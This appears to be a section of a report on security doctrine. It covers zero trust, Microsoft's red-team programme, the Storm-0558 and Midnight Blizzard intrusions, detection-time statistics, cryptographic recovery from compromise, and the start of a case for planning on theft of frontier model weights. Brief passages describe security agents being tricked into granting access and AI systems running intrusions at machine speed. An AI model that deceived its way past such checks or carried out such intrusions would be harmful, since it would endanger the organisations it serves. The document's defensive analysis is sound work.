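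The proposed defense is to configure and monitor both components carefully, and to log and audit every change. This should catch mistakes and deter a careless administrator. It is weaker against a skilled intruder, because an audit may find a malicious rule only after the intruder has used it, and someone who controls the engine may be able to tamper with its logs. A firm could do better by requiring two administrators to approve each change and keeping the logs on a separate system.

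An attacker can also do damage by disabling these components, since staff can't reach anything without them. Organisations can run copies in several places or in a well-protected cloud service. Rose and colleagues accept that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because cloud services fail too, and an attacker may be able to block the traffic of a single branch office.

Insiders are harder to stop. An employee whose job requires certain files will pass every check when asking for them, and so will an attacker who has that employee's credentials and laptop. Rose and colleagues suggest two defences. Multifactor authentication makes stolen credentials harder to use, but it doesn't stop an employee who decides to steal. An engine that tracks behaviour can notice unusual requests, but a patient thief can avoid making any. In the personnel example, someone who took 30 records every working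 day would stay within the normal range. Over 122 days, the median dwell time that Mandiant found for espionage, they would take about 2,600 records. Tighter limits would catch more thieves but also interrupt more honest staff.

Monitoring is limited because much of the traffic on a network may be encrypted in ways the organisation can't read, so it has to look for suspicious patterns in where the traffic goes and when. Monitoring records and access policies are also valuable to an intruder because they show which accounts can open which files. Rose and colleagues recommend giving both the strictest protection on the network and letting only designated administrators see them.

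Rose and colleagues also foresaw problems with software agents, including AI systems, that manage security in place of a human administrator. Such an agent may need only a stored key to log in, and an attacker might steal the key or trick the agent into granting access. Rose and colleagues suggest regular retuning to correct an agent's mistaken decisions, but retuning does little against deliberate deception. In 2020, they considered how these agents should prove their identity an open question.

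Finally, few organisations can convert all their systems to zero trust at once. The NIST team surveyed the market in 2020 and judged it too immature for widespread adoption, partly because no single product had all the necessary components. NIST has since worked with vendors, including Amazon Web Services and Appgate, on a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues). But old systems remain, and Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter defence indefinitely. They thought attackers might respond by starting with the systems that still trust everyone inside the perimeter.

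## Microsoft's practice of attacking itself, and how it fared against real intruders

An audit can show that a company has installed its defences, but finding out whether they work requires someone to attack them. Microsoft has had its own staff do this since about 2009. Chinese and Russian spies have also broken into the company's systems, and a US government review of one intrusion shows in unusual detail how well Microsoft's preparations worked.

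### How the exercises work

Microsoft's two main cloud services, Azure and Microsoft 365, each have a full-time red team and a separate blue team. The red teams use the methods of real intruders to attack the live systems that customers rely on. According to Microsoft, the engineers who run those systems get no warning. Shinder's *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* presents this as an assurance beyond the accreditations that cloud services normally collect.

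John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, described an early version of the programme at a conference in Sydney in 2013. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reports that his staff began with tabletop exercises, in which people from across the business talked through imaginary attacks, and then moved on to real ones. The red team finds a way in, plants backdoors, collects passwords and works its way towards what Walton called "the secrets". The blue team treats everything it detects as a genuine attack until it can trace it to the red team. If the blue team notices nothing within a set time, the red team triggers a response so that the defenders still get some practice.

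Besides detecting the attack, the blue team has to decide which alerts matter, find out how far the intruder has got, shut the intruder out and restore the systems. Afterwards the red team hands over a list of what it attacked, and the blue team hands over a list of what it found. Any attack that appears only on the red team's list is a gap, and Walton made closing those gaps the priority.

On The BlueHat Podcast (2024), Microsoft's Craig Nelson explained why his red team attacks live systems even after engineers have tested the design. He compared a cloud provider to a bank. The engineers who build the vault can test it against the attacks known at the time, but then the bank opens and customers start to use it. Nelson's team looks especially at the places where different technologies connect, which it calls "gray space". The most damaging flaw in the Chinese intrusion was in one of these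 places.

The red team is not allowed to deliberately target customers' accounts, applications or data. In Walton's time, it stole Microsoft's own internal data and fake data instead. It does try to break through the barriers that separate one customer from another. The rule probably makes the attacks only slightly less realistic, provided that the same barriers protect both the fake data and real customer data.

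The exercises create a risk, because the company pays people to learn how to break into it. Walton's group checked these people's backgrounds and recorded everything they did.

### What the teams measure

Walton's red team tracked its "mean time to pwnage", slang for the average time it took to gain control. The blue team tried to reduce the average times to detection and recovery. These measures are useful together because an attack is a race. The defenders prevent the loss when

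d + r < c

where c is the time the intruder needs to get from the first machine to the target, d is the dwell time, and r is the time the defenders need to shut the intruder out after detection. Say a red team needs 30 hours to reach a store of passwords and the blue team notices after 20. The blue team wins if it can evict the attackers in 6 hours and loses if it needs 12. (The numbers are invented.) Internal barriers increase c, monitoring reduces d, and automation reduces r.

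Walton said that a team that took months or years to recover had failed. He wanted recovery within hours, or days at most, because attackers notice when defenders begin to respond. They may then leave and come back later, or plant more backdoors while they still can.

Exercises give more precise figures than real incidents because the red team knows exactly when it got in, but the forced response can distort them. If the red team reveals itself after 30 days, detection would have taken longer than that, so an average that counts the case as 30 days is too low. Neither Walton's talk, as iTnews reports it, nor Microsoft's description of the programme gives any results, so outsiders can't tell how much the times have improved.

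### What the exercises led to

Walton listed the investments that a company would find it wanted after running such exercises. They included faster patching, central monitoring and four measures that limit what an intruder can do:

- **Just-in-time access:** engineers have no permanent administrator rights. They request them for a task and, as Microsoft explains, receive separate credentials that expire after a set period. An intruder who takes over an engineer's computer at a random moment will probably find no such rights to use.
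- **Rolling secrets:** the company regularly replaces its passwords and certificates, so that stolen ones stop working.
- **Dynamic isolation:** defenders can quickly cut a suspect machine off from the rest.
- **Automatic recovery:** systems return to a known good state without waiting for someone to rebuild them by hand.

Microsoft has also automated part of the red team's work. A tool repeats a growing set of standard attacks in parts of Microsoft 365, and the blue team checks whether each one triggers the expected alert.

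Later, Microsoft added a green team of "fixers" to deal with high-risk, systemic problems in Azure. For example, if a red team finds a password in a configuration file, the blue team can change that password within the hour. But if a hundred services store passwords the same way, someone has to change how all of them work. Both intrusions described below exploited old systems that needed this kind of repair.

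### Storm-0558

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. It broke into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most complete report on the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate major incidents.

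The group didn't need anyone's password, because it could forge the login tokens that confirm a user's identity, as the SolarWinds intruders had done. Microsoft's identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature. The attack went as follows:

1. Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.
2. It used the key to forge tokens in the names of the people whose mail it wanted.
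3. It presented the tokens to Exchange Online. A consumer key should not have worked there, but Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and enterprise keys in one list without properly updating the software that told them apart.
4. The mail service accepted the tokens, and the group downloaded the mail.

With the key and this flaw together, the group could open almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

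Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its enterprise login system replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. After a major outage linked to this manual process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no alert for old keys still in use. So a key from 2016 still worked in 2023, ten years after Walton had recommended rolling secrets.

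The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to catch unusual entries. They saw anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the alert went off the next day. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

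Microsoft at first assumed the intruders had used stolen credentials or compromised devices. Ten days later, on 26 June, its staff realised the company's own identity system had never issued the tokens. By the end of the next day they had disabled the key and cleared the credentials derived from it. Storm-0558 almost immediately started phishing the same people, a good sign that it had lost its access. The disabled key then helped the investigators, because any token signed with it had to be a forgery.

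By then the group had been able to read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The access may have started earlier, because the estimate relied on logs that went back only 30 days. Other victims had even less evidence. The Commerce Department, for example, didn't have the premium licence, and Microsoft could turn on the extra logging only for future activity.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

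Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's network before. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a network-technology firm, and later let one of Affirmed's engineers connect to its corporate network from a laptop that the group had already compromised. The group was on the network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is linked to the stolen key but has found no direct evidence.

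### The Review Board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Replacing the key on time would have made the stolen one useless. Separating consumer keys from enterprise keys would have kept the group out of government mail, and a check for tokens that Microsoft had not issued would probably have stopped or exposed the attack. The Board also criticised the lack of logs that might have shown how the key was stolen.

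Any such list looks obvious in hindsight, so comparing Microsoft with other cloud companies provides stronger evidence. Google had redesigned its identity system after Operation Aurora, and where possible it now records each credential it issues in a database, so a forged one has no matching entry. Amazon's system signs each request separately, so a captured signature can authorise only the action it was made for. Oracle gives each customer its own keys. These companies had planned for stolen credentials or keys, and Microsoft had at least as much reason to do so. Google's analysts have linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora.

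In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a summary of the review by a board member, Joyce (2024) attributes the intrusion to business decisions that gave enterprise security too low a priority. Joyce also credits Microsoft with a significant effort to repair its older systems.

### Midnight Blizzard

In January 2024, while the Board was still at work, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, its name for the group within Russia's foreign intelligence service that had also carried out the SolarWinds operation. In late November 2023 the intruders had tried common passwords on a number of accounts and got into an old test account without multifactor authentication. From there they took over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate network, and used it to open employees' mailboxes, including those of senior executives and security staff.

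Microsoft's own security team detected this intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. The intruders had found passwords and other secrets in the stolen emails and kept trying to use them after being detected. In March, Microsoft reported that they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

The case was outside the Board's remit, but the Board took it as a further sign that Microsoft had not yet given security the priority it needed. Much of the purpose of an assume-breach programme is to find and close routes like the one from a test account to an executive's inbox.

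### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft initially told the Board that the errors in its September announcement were "not material". After the report came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised.

By then Microsoft had begun a large repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative, announced in November 2023. Its November 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, puts the effort at the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers. In the most direct repair, according to an April 2025 report with the same title, Microsoft moved the keys that sign consumer and enterprise tokens into protected hardware and began replacing them automatically. SecurityWeek reported that spring that Microsoft had nearly completed five of the programme's 28 objectives and made significant progress on another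 11.

The figures below come from a summary by Microsoft of the November 2025 report.

| Weakness in the intrusions | Repair | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders obtained a signing key | Put the machines that sign enterprise tokens under confidential computing | About 95% moved |
| Mail service accepted the wrong kind of key | Check tokens with one standard set of software | More than 94% of enterprise tokens within Microsoft |
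| Old test systems led into the corporate network | Retire unused systems | A further 560,000 customer-style environments and 83,000 applications removed |
| Secrets from one system opened another | Keep secrets within their own environment | About 98%, up from about 94% in April 2025 |
| Investigators lacked logs | Keep logs for two years in a standard format | More than 72% of services use the format |
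| A customer noticed first | Write more detection rules | More than 250 in use, over 50 of them new |

The listed repairs match the failures well, but the figures come from Microsoft itself and mostly measure how widely it has installed each repair. Gaps in installation also matter, since Midnight Blizzard needed only one neglected account. Figures for how quickly the blue teams now catch the red teams would be better evidence of whether the repairs work. Geller reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI* (September 2026) that Microsoft's leaders say they are seeing results.

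### Did the doctrine fail?

Microsoft mostly failed to follow its own doctrine. It defines assume breach as treating applications, networks and identities as "insecure and already compromised". A team that applied this to the consumer login system would have asked what a thief could do with a signing key, how long the key would work, and who would notice. In 2023 a thief with a key could read almost anyone's mail, the key had no effective expiry date, and only customers who had bought the right licence might notice.

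The State Department came much closer to following the doctrine. Its staff assumed that someone might be reading their mail, collected the records that would show it, and investigated an alert they could easily have dismissed. Few organisations could have done the same, because the log was expensive and very large, and the staff drew on three years' experience of unusual mailbox access to write the alert.

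Still, the doctrine had a weakness apart from Microsoft's lapses. Storm-0558 could forge its tokens on its own computers, where no blue team could see it. Exercises built around intruders who move from machine to machine poorly prepare defenders for a thief who has already left with the key. Microsoft could at least make the stolen key worthless by disabling it.

The decision about key rotation points to a more general weakness, which is that a red team can show managers a gap but can't make them accept an outage to close it. Every customer could see the outage, while the theft of a key was only a possibility. Microsoft skipped a basic precaution for two years despite its money and experience, so other organisations that adopt the doctrine will probably skip some too.

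### Are defenders getting faster?

One company's intrusions are weak evidence about defenders in general. The longest public record of detection times comes from Mandiant, which has published the median dwell time in its investigations for every year since 2011. The series below is from the 2026 edition of M-Trends by Kutscher.

| Year | Median days | Year | Median days | Year | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
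| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

Part of the fall from more than a year to two weeks reflects a change in the attackers rather than better detection. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025. Walton's red team did much the same when it set off a response that the blue team had failed to start.

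Suppose that an investigator handles ten espionage cases one year, each with a dwell time of 120 days. The next year brings ten more just like them and twelve ransomware cases of 5 days each. The median falls from 120 days to 5, though nobody has become any better at catching spies. (These numbers are invented too.)

Ransomware can't account for the whole improvement. It made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and attackers announced themselves in 14% of all cases. Kutscher's figures show that the median time to detection fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025 when victims found the intruder themselves, and from 320 days to 25 when outsiders such as the police told them. Ransomware affects these figures too, because a company that finds its files locked may count that as its own discovery, but a fall this large probably includes some real progress. The share of intrusions lasting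 more than six months also dropped, from about 32% in 2018 to about 12% in 2025.

Progress against spies is much less certain. Their intrusions lasted a median of 122 days in 2025, almost nine times the overall median of 14, and Mandiant attributes the recent rise in the overall median largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions with one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, but many companies delete their logs after 90 days, which can make an intrusion look shorter than it was. An AI developer worried about foreign intelligence services should therefore plan for intrusions of at least 122 days rather than 14.

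### Attacks that AI runs

A newer objection is that even a good blue team may be too slow. Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, argues that defenders who assumed a breach also assumed the intruder was human. If an AI system can get from entry to theft in minutes, an alert that a person reads an hour later comes too late to prevent the theft. In the race above, c would then be too short for any human team to keep d + r below it. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) likewise describes AI as accelerating attacks and tells organisations to defend themselves "at machine speed".

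Bianco, a researcher at Cisco, gives no measured times, and both Cisco and Microsoft sell security products. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to a second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This was largely because the groups cooperated more closely, with the first installing the second's tools during the break-in. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, but the data end in December 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

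Better evidence exists for how long people take to respond. In the Cyber Safety Review Board's account of Storm-0558, the State Department's staff called Microsoft about a day after the first anomaly and took four days to establish that an intruder had opened six accounts. Microsoft needed another week to recognise the forged tokens. Even these skilled teams, working on an urgent case, would have been far too slow to stop an attack that finished within an hour, whether a person or an AI system ran it.

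Bianco proposes automating the investigation and authorising some responses in advance, with people supervising. This could reduce r to seconds, but false alarms would cause more disruption. Big Yellow Taxi had gone off for innocent reasons before June 2023, and a system that locked a diplomat's mailbox each time would soon have been switched off. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to make an organisation shut itself down.

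Bianco also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no honest user would touch. An AI intruder that searches everything may be more likely than a person to try them. This is plausible, but Bianco offers no test of it, and attackers could train their systems to be more careful.

Barriers set up in advance hold up better against a fast intruder than detection does, because they don't depend on anyone reacting in time. If an account has no permission to open a file, an intruder using that account can't open it by working faster. Bianco accepts that detection will sometimes be too slow and therefore recommends segmentation, zero trust and least privilege. An AI intruder may still find a flaw in a barrier sooner than a person would, so defenders also have to repair flaws faster.

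How much speed matters depends on what the intruder wants. Storm-0558 wanted a continuing supply of mail, so Microsoft protected the messages people sent in July by shutting the group out in June. A thief who wants a single copy of a file has succeeded once the copy is complete. But AI can't shorten every step of such a theft, because terabytes of weights still take hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

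## The theory of recovery from compromise

Evicting Storm-0558 did not bring back the mail it had already copied. Cryptographers and game theorists have worked out when a defender can recover from a compromise like this, and it depends mostly on whether the defender can make the intruder's copy useless.

### Ciphers and keys

The oldest version of the idea comes from military ciphers. A cipher combines a general method for scrambling messages with a short key, such as a word or number, that sets how the method works on a given occasion. In the 1880s the French army relied on code dictionaries, so an enemy who captured one had the whole system.

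Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the method should not need to be secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that officers should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has to give its cipher to many people and might lose it in any battle. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form of the rule, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should count as public knowledge.

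In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption, that the enemy knows the system, and called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He wanted the key to be as small as possible, because the sender has to deliver it by a route the enemy can't intercept. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a small key generally rules it out. But a small key makes recovery faster, because an army can replace a word much faster than it can print a new dictionary and deliver it to every officer.

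Garratt (2018), in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, recounts how the crew of HMS Bulldog captured a German Enigma machine and its codebooks from a submarine in 1941. The codebooks listed the machine's settings for each day of the month, so they were no help in reading new messages once those dates had passed, but what the British learned about the machine itself stayed useful.

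Changing keys reliably is difficult. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a weak cipher was good enough, because battle orders matter for only three or four hours and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who had worked out a key could also immediately read every later message sent in it. He agreed that an army must be able to change its keys, but called this a deceptive advantage because nobody could count on doing it throughout a long campaign. Microsoft likewise stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after an outage.

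Changing a stolen key, even promptly, protects only the messages the army sends afterward. The enemy can still use the old key to read any recorded messages that were encrypted with it.

### Splitting a secret among several machines

Some secrets can't change. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem, and its examples include medical records, wills and Coca-Cola's formula. The owner of such a secret can still avoid keeping it in any one place.

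They built on a method by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, which splits a secret into shares and gives one to each of several machines. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five shares are enough to recover the secret, and two reveal nothing about it. The owner picks a random curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the secret, and gives machine 1 the value f(1), machine 2 the value f(2), and so on. Three points fix a curve of this kind, while two points leave every value of s possible. Say the secret is 42 and the curve is 42 + 5x + 3x². The first three machines hold 50, 64 and 84, and anyone with all three can work out that

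s = 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

(Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number. With ordinary whole numbers, two shares would give something away.)

A patient attacker can defeat this scheme by breaking into one machine this year and two more over the next few years. Earlier researchers had ruled that out by assuming that an attacker could corrupt only a fixed fraction of the machines over the system's lifetime. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) dropped that assumption. Its attacker, now known as a mobile adversary, may eventually infect every machine, but only a fraction at any one time.

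The defence changes the shares without changing the secret. At the start of each period, say a week, the machines add a second random curve that equals zero at x = 0. Each machine contributes part of this curve, so no single machine chooses it. Each machine then erases its old share. In this example, the added curve is 2x + x².

| Machine | Share in week 1 | Amount added | Share in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
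| 1 | 50 | 3 | 53 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 84 | 15 | 99 |
| 4 | 110 | 24 | 134 |
| 5 | 142 | 35 | 177 |

The new shares still give 42, since 3 × 53 − 3 × 72 + 99 = 42. But an attacker who took the first two shares in week 1 and the third in week 2 gets the wrong answer, 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 99 = 57. The attacker could break into machines 1 and 2 in the first week, 3 and 4 in the second and 5 in the third, and hold a share from every machine without learning the secret. Breaking into three machines in the same week would reveal it, and no later refresh would help.

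Herzberg and colleagues point out that if a secret has to last five years, weekly refreshes cut the time an attacker has to break into enough machines from five years to one week. Suppose each of five machines has a 1% chance of being compromised in any week, independently of the others, and the defender cleans all five every weekend. Over five years, the attacker's chance of collecting three usable shares is about 99.6% without refreshes and about 0.3% with them.

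The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the machines are compromised independently. If all five run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them in an afternoon. The assumption would be more reasonable if the machines had different software and different administrators.

Ostrovsky and Yung also list what the defender must be able to do:

- Detect infected machines and restart them from a clean copy of their software, which takes some hardware the attacker can't alter.
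- Generate new random numbers after the restart that the attacker can't predict from what was on the machine before.
- Clean machines at least as fast as the attacker infects them. Otherwise the attacker ends up with the whole network, which they call "a hopeless case".
- Erase old data. If machine 3 kept its week 1 share, an intruder who arrived in week 2 could combine it with two others from week 1.

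The intruder must be gone before the refresh begins. Herzberg and colleagues count a machine that the attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in both the old and new periods. An attacker who stays on machines 1 and 2 through the weekend therefore needs only one more machine in week 2.

The owner also has to use the secret without exposing it. If someone combines three shares on one computer, an intruder there can copy the secret. For keys that sign documents, Herzberg and colleagues describe how the machines can produce a signature jointly without any machine ever holding the whole key. This doesn't work for secrets that someone needs to read, such as a medical record.

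### Conversations that heal

A phone holds the keys to its owner's conversations, so an attacker who copies everything on the phone has those keys too. *On Post-compromise Security* (2016), by Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers and Luke Garratt, defined post-compromise security as the ability to protect future messages after an attacker has learned a party's secrets, and showed that some protocols can achieve it. According to Garratt, researchers used to think that no protocol could guarantee anything about communication with a party whose secrets had been stolen.

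Suppose an attacker copies all the keys on Anna's phone. Anna then carries on a conversation with Ben:

1. Anna's phone picks a new random number and sends Ben's phone a value calculated from it. Ben's phone does the same in return.
2. Each phone combines its own number with the value it received. Both arrive at the same result, but someone who saw only the two values can't feasibly work it out. Cryptographers call this a Diffie–Hellman exchange.
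3. Both phones mix the result into the key for their next messages. The attacker's copy of the key is now out of date.

A messaging protocol can recover from the theft of its keys by exchanging fresh key material, even if no one notices the theft. Signal's version, the Double Ratchet, does this as messages go back and forth, and WhatsApp and Google Messages use it too. The attacker can still read messages sent between the theft and the exchange, and the length of that gap varies with the protocol. Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, in *How fast do you heal?*, classify protocols by how quickly they recover. Protocols protect messages from before the theft separately, by deleting old keys. This protection is called forward secrecy.

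Healing works only if the attacker does nothing but listen during the exchange. An attacker who controls the connection could use the stolen keys to pose as Anna, send Ben's phone a different value and stay in the conversation.

*Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024) describes a further problem, which arises because phones break and people restore them from old backups. Signal therefore lets a phone that has lost its latest keys open a new session with the long-term keys that identify its owner, and two users can have up to 40 sessions. An attacker with a copy of Anna's long-term keys can also open a new session with Ben, even after all the existing sessions have healed. Ben's phone cannot distinguish the attacker from Anna with a restored backup.

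Cremers and colleagues proved that any messaging system, not only Signal, will fall short of full post-compromise security if it lets people carry on after losing their latest keys. Making it easier for those people to carry on also helps thieves who copied their keys. Designers can limit the damage with stricter rules for new sessions, and the researchers propose a set that gives better protection than current apps do.

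### FlipIt and the price of control

These cryptographic results show whether a refresh can work, but not how often to do one. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised a game to study that question in *FlipIt*. Three of the game's four inventors worked at RSA Laboratories, part of a security company that suffered a targeted attack in 2011, according to *FlipThem*, a later extension of the game. *FlipIt* argues that designers should expect repeated total compromise, including the theft of keys, and says that the NSA directorate run by Debora Plunkett was already working on a similar assumption.

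A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can make a move to seize it at any time. The defender might reinstall the server's software, and the attacker might break in again. Neither can see the other's moves, so a player learns who held the resource only by moving again. Each player's score is the share of time they control the resource, minus a fixed amount for each move they make.

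In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and choose their starting times at random. The defender makes α moves a day and the attacker β, where α is at least as large as β. The attacker's share of control follows in three steps:

1. The defender's resets are 1/α days apart and the attacker's entries are 1/β days apart. Since entries are no more frequent than resets, at most one falls between two resets, and the chance that one does is (1/α) ÷ (1/β) = β/α.
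2. The entry is equally likely to come at any point between the two resets. On average it comes halfway, so the attacker holds the resource for half of that interval.
3. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

β/α × 1/2 = β/(2α)

Suppose the defender resets a server every 10 days and the attacker gets in every 40 days. The attacker then holds the server for an average of 5 days in every 40, or 12.5% of the time. Resetting every 5 days would halve this to 6.25%. Regular resets are useful against intruders who are good at hiding because the defender doesn't have to detect them.

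*BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, starts from the opposite case, where the attacker moves more often than the defender. By the same reasoning, the defender then holds the server for a fraction α/(2β) of the time, where α is the defender's move rate and β the attacker's, and the attacker holds it for the rest. For example, an attacker who enters every 5 days holds the server 75% of the time if the defender resets it every 10 days.

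Costs determine who can afford to keep playing. Let an entry cost the attacker as much as k₁ days of control are worth to them. When resets are more frequent than entries, the attacker's net gain per day is

β/(2α) − k₁β = β × (1/(2α) − k₁)

If α is greater than 1/(2k₁), the expression in brackets is negative and the attacker loses by playing at all. For example, if each entry costs the attacker the value of six days of control, resets more often than every 12 days should drive the attacker away. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap and frequent, and see particular promise in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a company can easily rebuild from a clean copy. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to virtual machines, password resets and key rotation.

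Van Dijk and colleagues also found the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing how often it moves. If each reset costs the defender k₀, each entry costs the attacker k₁, and k₀ is less than k₁, their result implies that the attacker holds the resource for k₀/(2k₁) of the time. A defender whose resets cost a tenth as much as the attacker's entries would lose control 5% of the time. With equal costs, each side holds the resource half the time, and its costs equal its gains. An attacker who wants the resource badly enough is hard to deter by making entry more costly, because k₁ is measured in days of control and shrinks as the attacker values each day more.

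Regular resets are weak against an attacker who knows the schedule. Someone who has stolen a password can check whether the owner has changed it by trying to log in. If the owner changes it every 10 days and the attacker can always steal the new one immediately, the attacker has access almost all the time. Resets at random intervals prevent this, because the attacker can't predict the next one from the time of the last. With random intervals averaging 10 days, an attacker who enters every 10 days would have access about 63% of the time. But van Dijk and colleagues proved that regular resets do better against an attacker who can't see them, so the right choice depends on how much the attacker can learn.

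A reset also has to remove the attacker. In one variation of the game, reinstalling all the software removes an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw, but installing a security update does not. A defender who only installed updates could do so every day without regaining control of the server.

### Secrets that one theft destroys

Van Dijk and colleagues designed their game for attackers who want lasting control and excluded those with a "one-time mission". An attacker who wants to steal a recipe needs to control the server only long enough to copy it, so whether they ever gain control matters much more than the share of time they hold it.

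Suppose that thefts happen at random at a constant average rate λ. In a very short time Δ, the chance of a theft is about λΔ. Divide a longer time t into n equal steps. The secret survives each step with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, so it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

P(still secret after time t) = e^(−λt)

If thefts happen once every 40 days on average, a secret has a 37% chance of lasting 40 days and about a 0.01% chance of lasting a year. In the FlipIt example, an attacker who broke in just as often controlled the server only 12.5% of the time, no matter how long the contest lasted. If the attacker copies the recipe on every entry, a defence that works well for the server does almost nothing to protect the recipe.

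A lower theft rate gives the owner more time. At 0.1 thefts a year, the chance that the secret survives is 61% after five years and 37% after ten. Better security can slow this decline but can't reverse it. If the owner cuts the rate to 0.02 after the fifth year, the ten-year figure rises from 37% to 55%, which is still below the five-year figure of 61%. Resets also lower the rate, by evicting some intruders before they reach the secret, but a reset after the theft can't make the secret safe again.

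An investigation that finds no sign of theft may make the owner more confident that the secret is safe, but it does not change whether somebody has a copy. Finding nothing would be weak reassurance if the logs were as short-lived as those Microsoft's customers had.

The formula assumes a constant rate of theft, which is rare because real thefts come in clusters, for instance when criminals learn of a new software flaw. It also covers only the first theft, although a second thief may do more harm. Some secrets lose their value with time anyway. The battlefield orders that Kerckhoffs's opponents had in mind needed to stay secret for only a few hours. For secrets like these, the defender can set t to the length of time that secrecy matters.

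### The condition for recovery

The results above imply that a compromise is recoverable if the defender can evict the intruder and make whatever the intruder copied useless for further harm. Both are necessary. An intruder who is still on the machine can read a new password, and one who has been evicted can still use the old password wherever it works.

| What the intruder copied | What the defender replaces | What stays lost |
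|---|---|---|
| A password or signing key | The password or key | Anything the intruder read or did with it |
| Two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme | All five shares | Nothing |
| The keys on a phone | The keys, through a new exchange | Messages sent before the exchange |
| A recipe or medical record | Nothing | The secret itself |

Most real intrusions combine several rows. A company can replace every key an intruder took and still have lost the files that those keys opened. The loss from an intrusion is roughly

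L = hT + V

where T is how long the intruder stays in control, h is the harm done per day, and V is the lasting harm from what the intruder copied. Recovery limits T. The compromise is recoverable when V is zero, or small enough to ignore.

Suppose an intruder's control costs a firm $100,000 a day, and better preparation would shorten that control from 40 days to 10. If the intruder copied nothing of lasting value, the loss falls from $4 million to $1 million. If the intruder copied a design worth $50 million to a competitor, the preparation still saves $3 million, but the loss only falls from $54 million to $51 million, so the firm would suffer 94% of it anyway.

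To reduce V, the firm has to act before the copy is complete or make the copy less useful. The firm can recover from a stolen password by issuing a new one, but if it can't replace a secret, it has to stop every intruder before the copy is complete or split the secret so that one successful intruder gets only a share.

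## Whether theft of frontier weights is a reasonable planning assumption

Frontier weights resemble a recipe more than a password, because once somebody has copied them the developer can't make the copy useless. A developer or government therefore has to decide before any theft whether to prepare for one. The case for preparing runs as follows:

1. Top-tier states want the weights of frontier models.
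2. They can get past the defences that developers have now.
3. Developers will not improve those defences in time.
4. So developers and governments should plan on theft.

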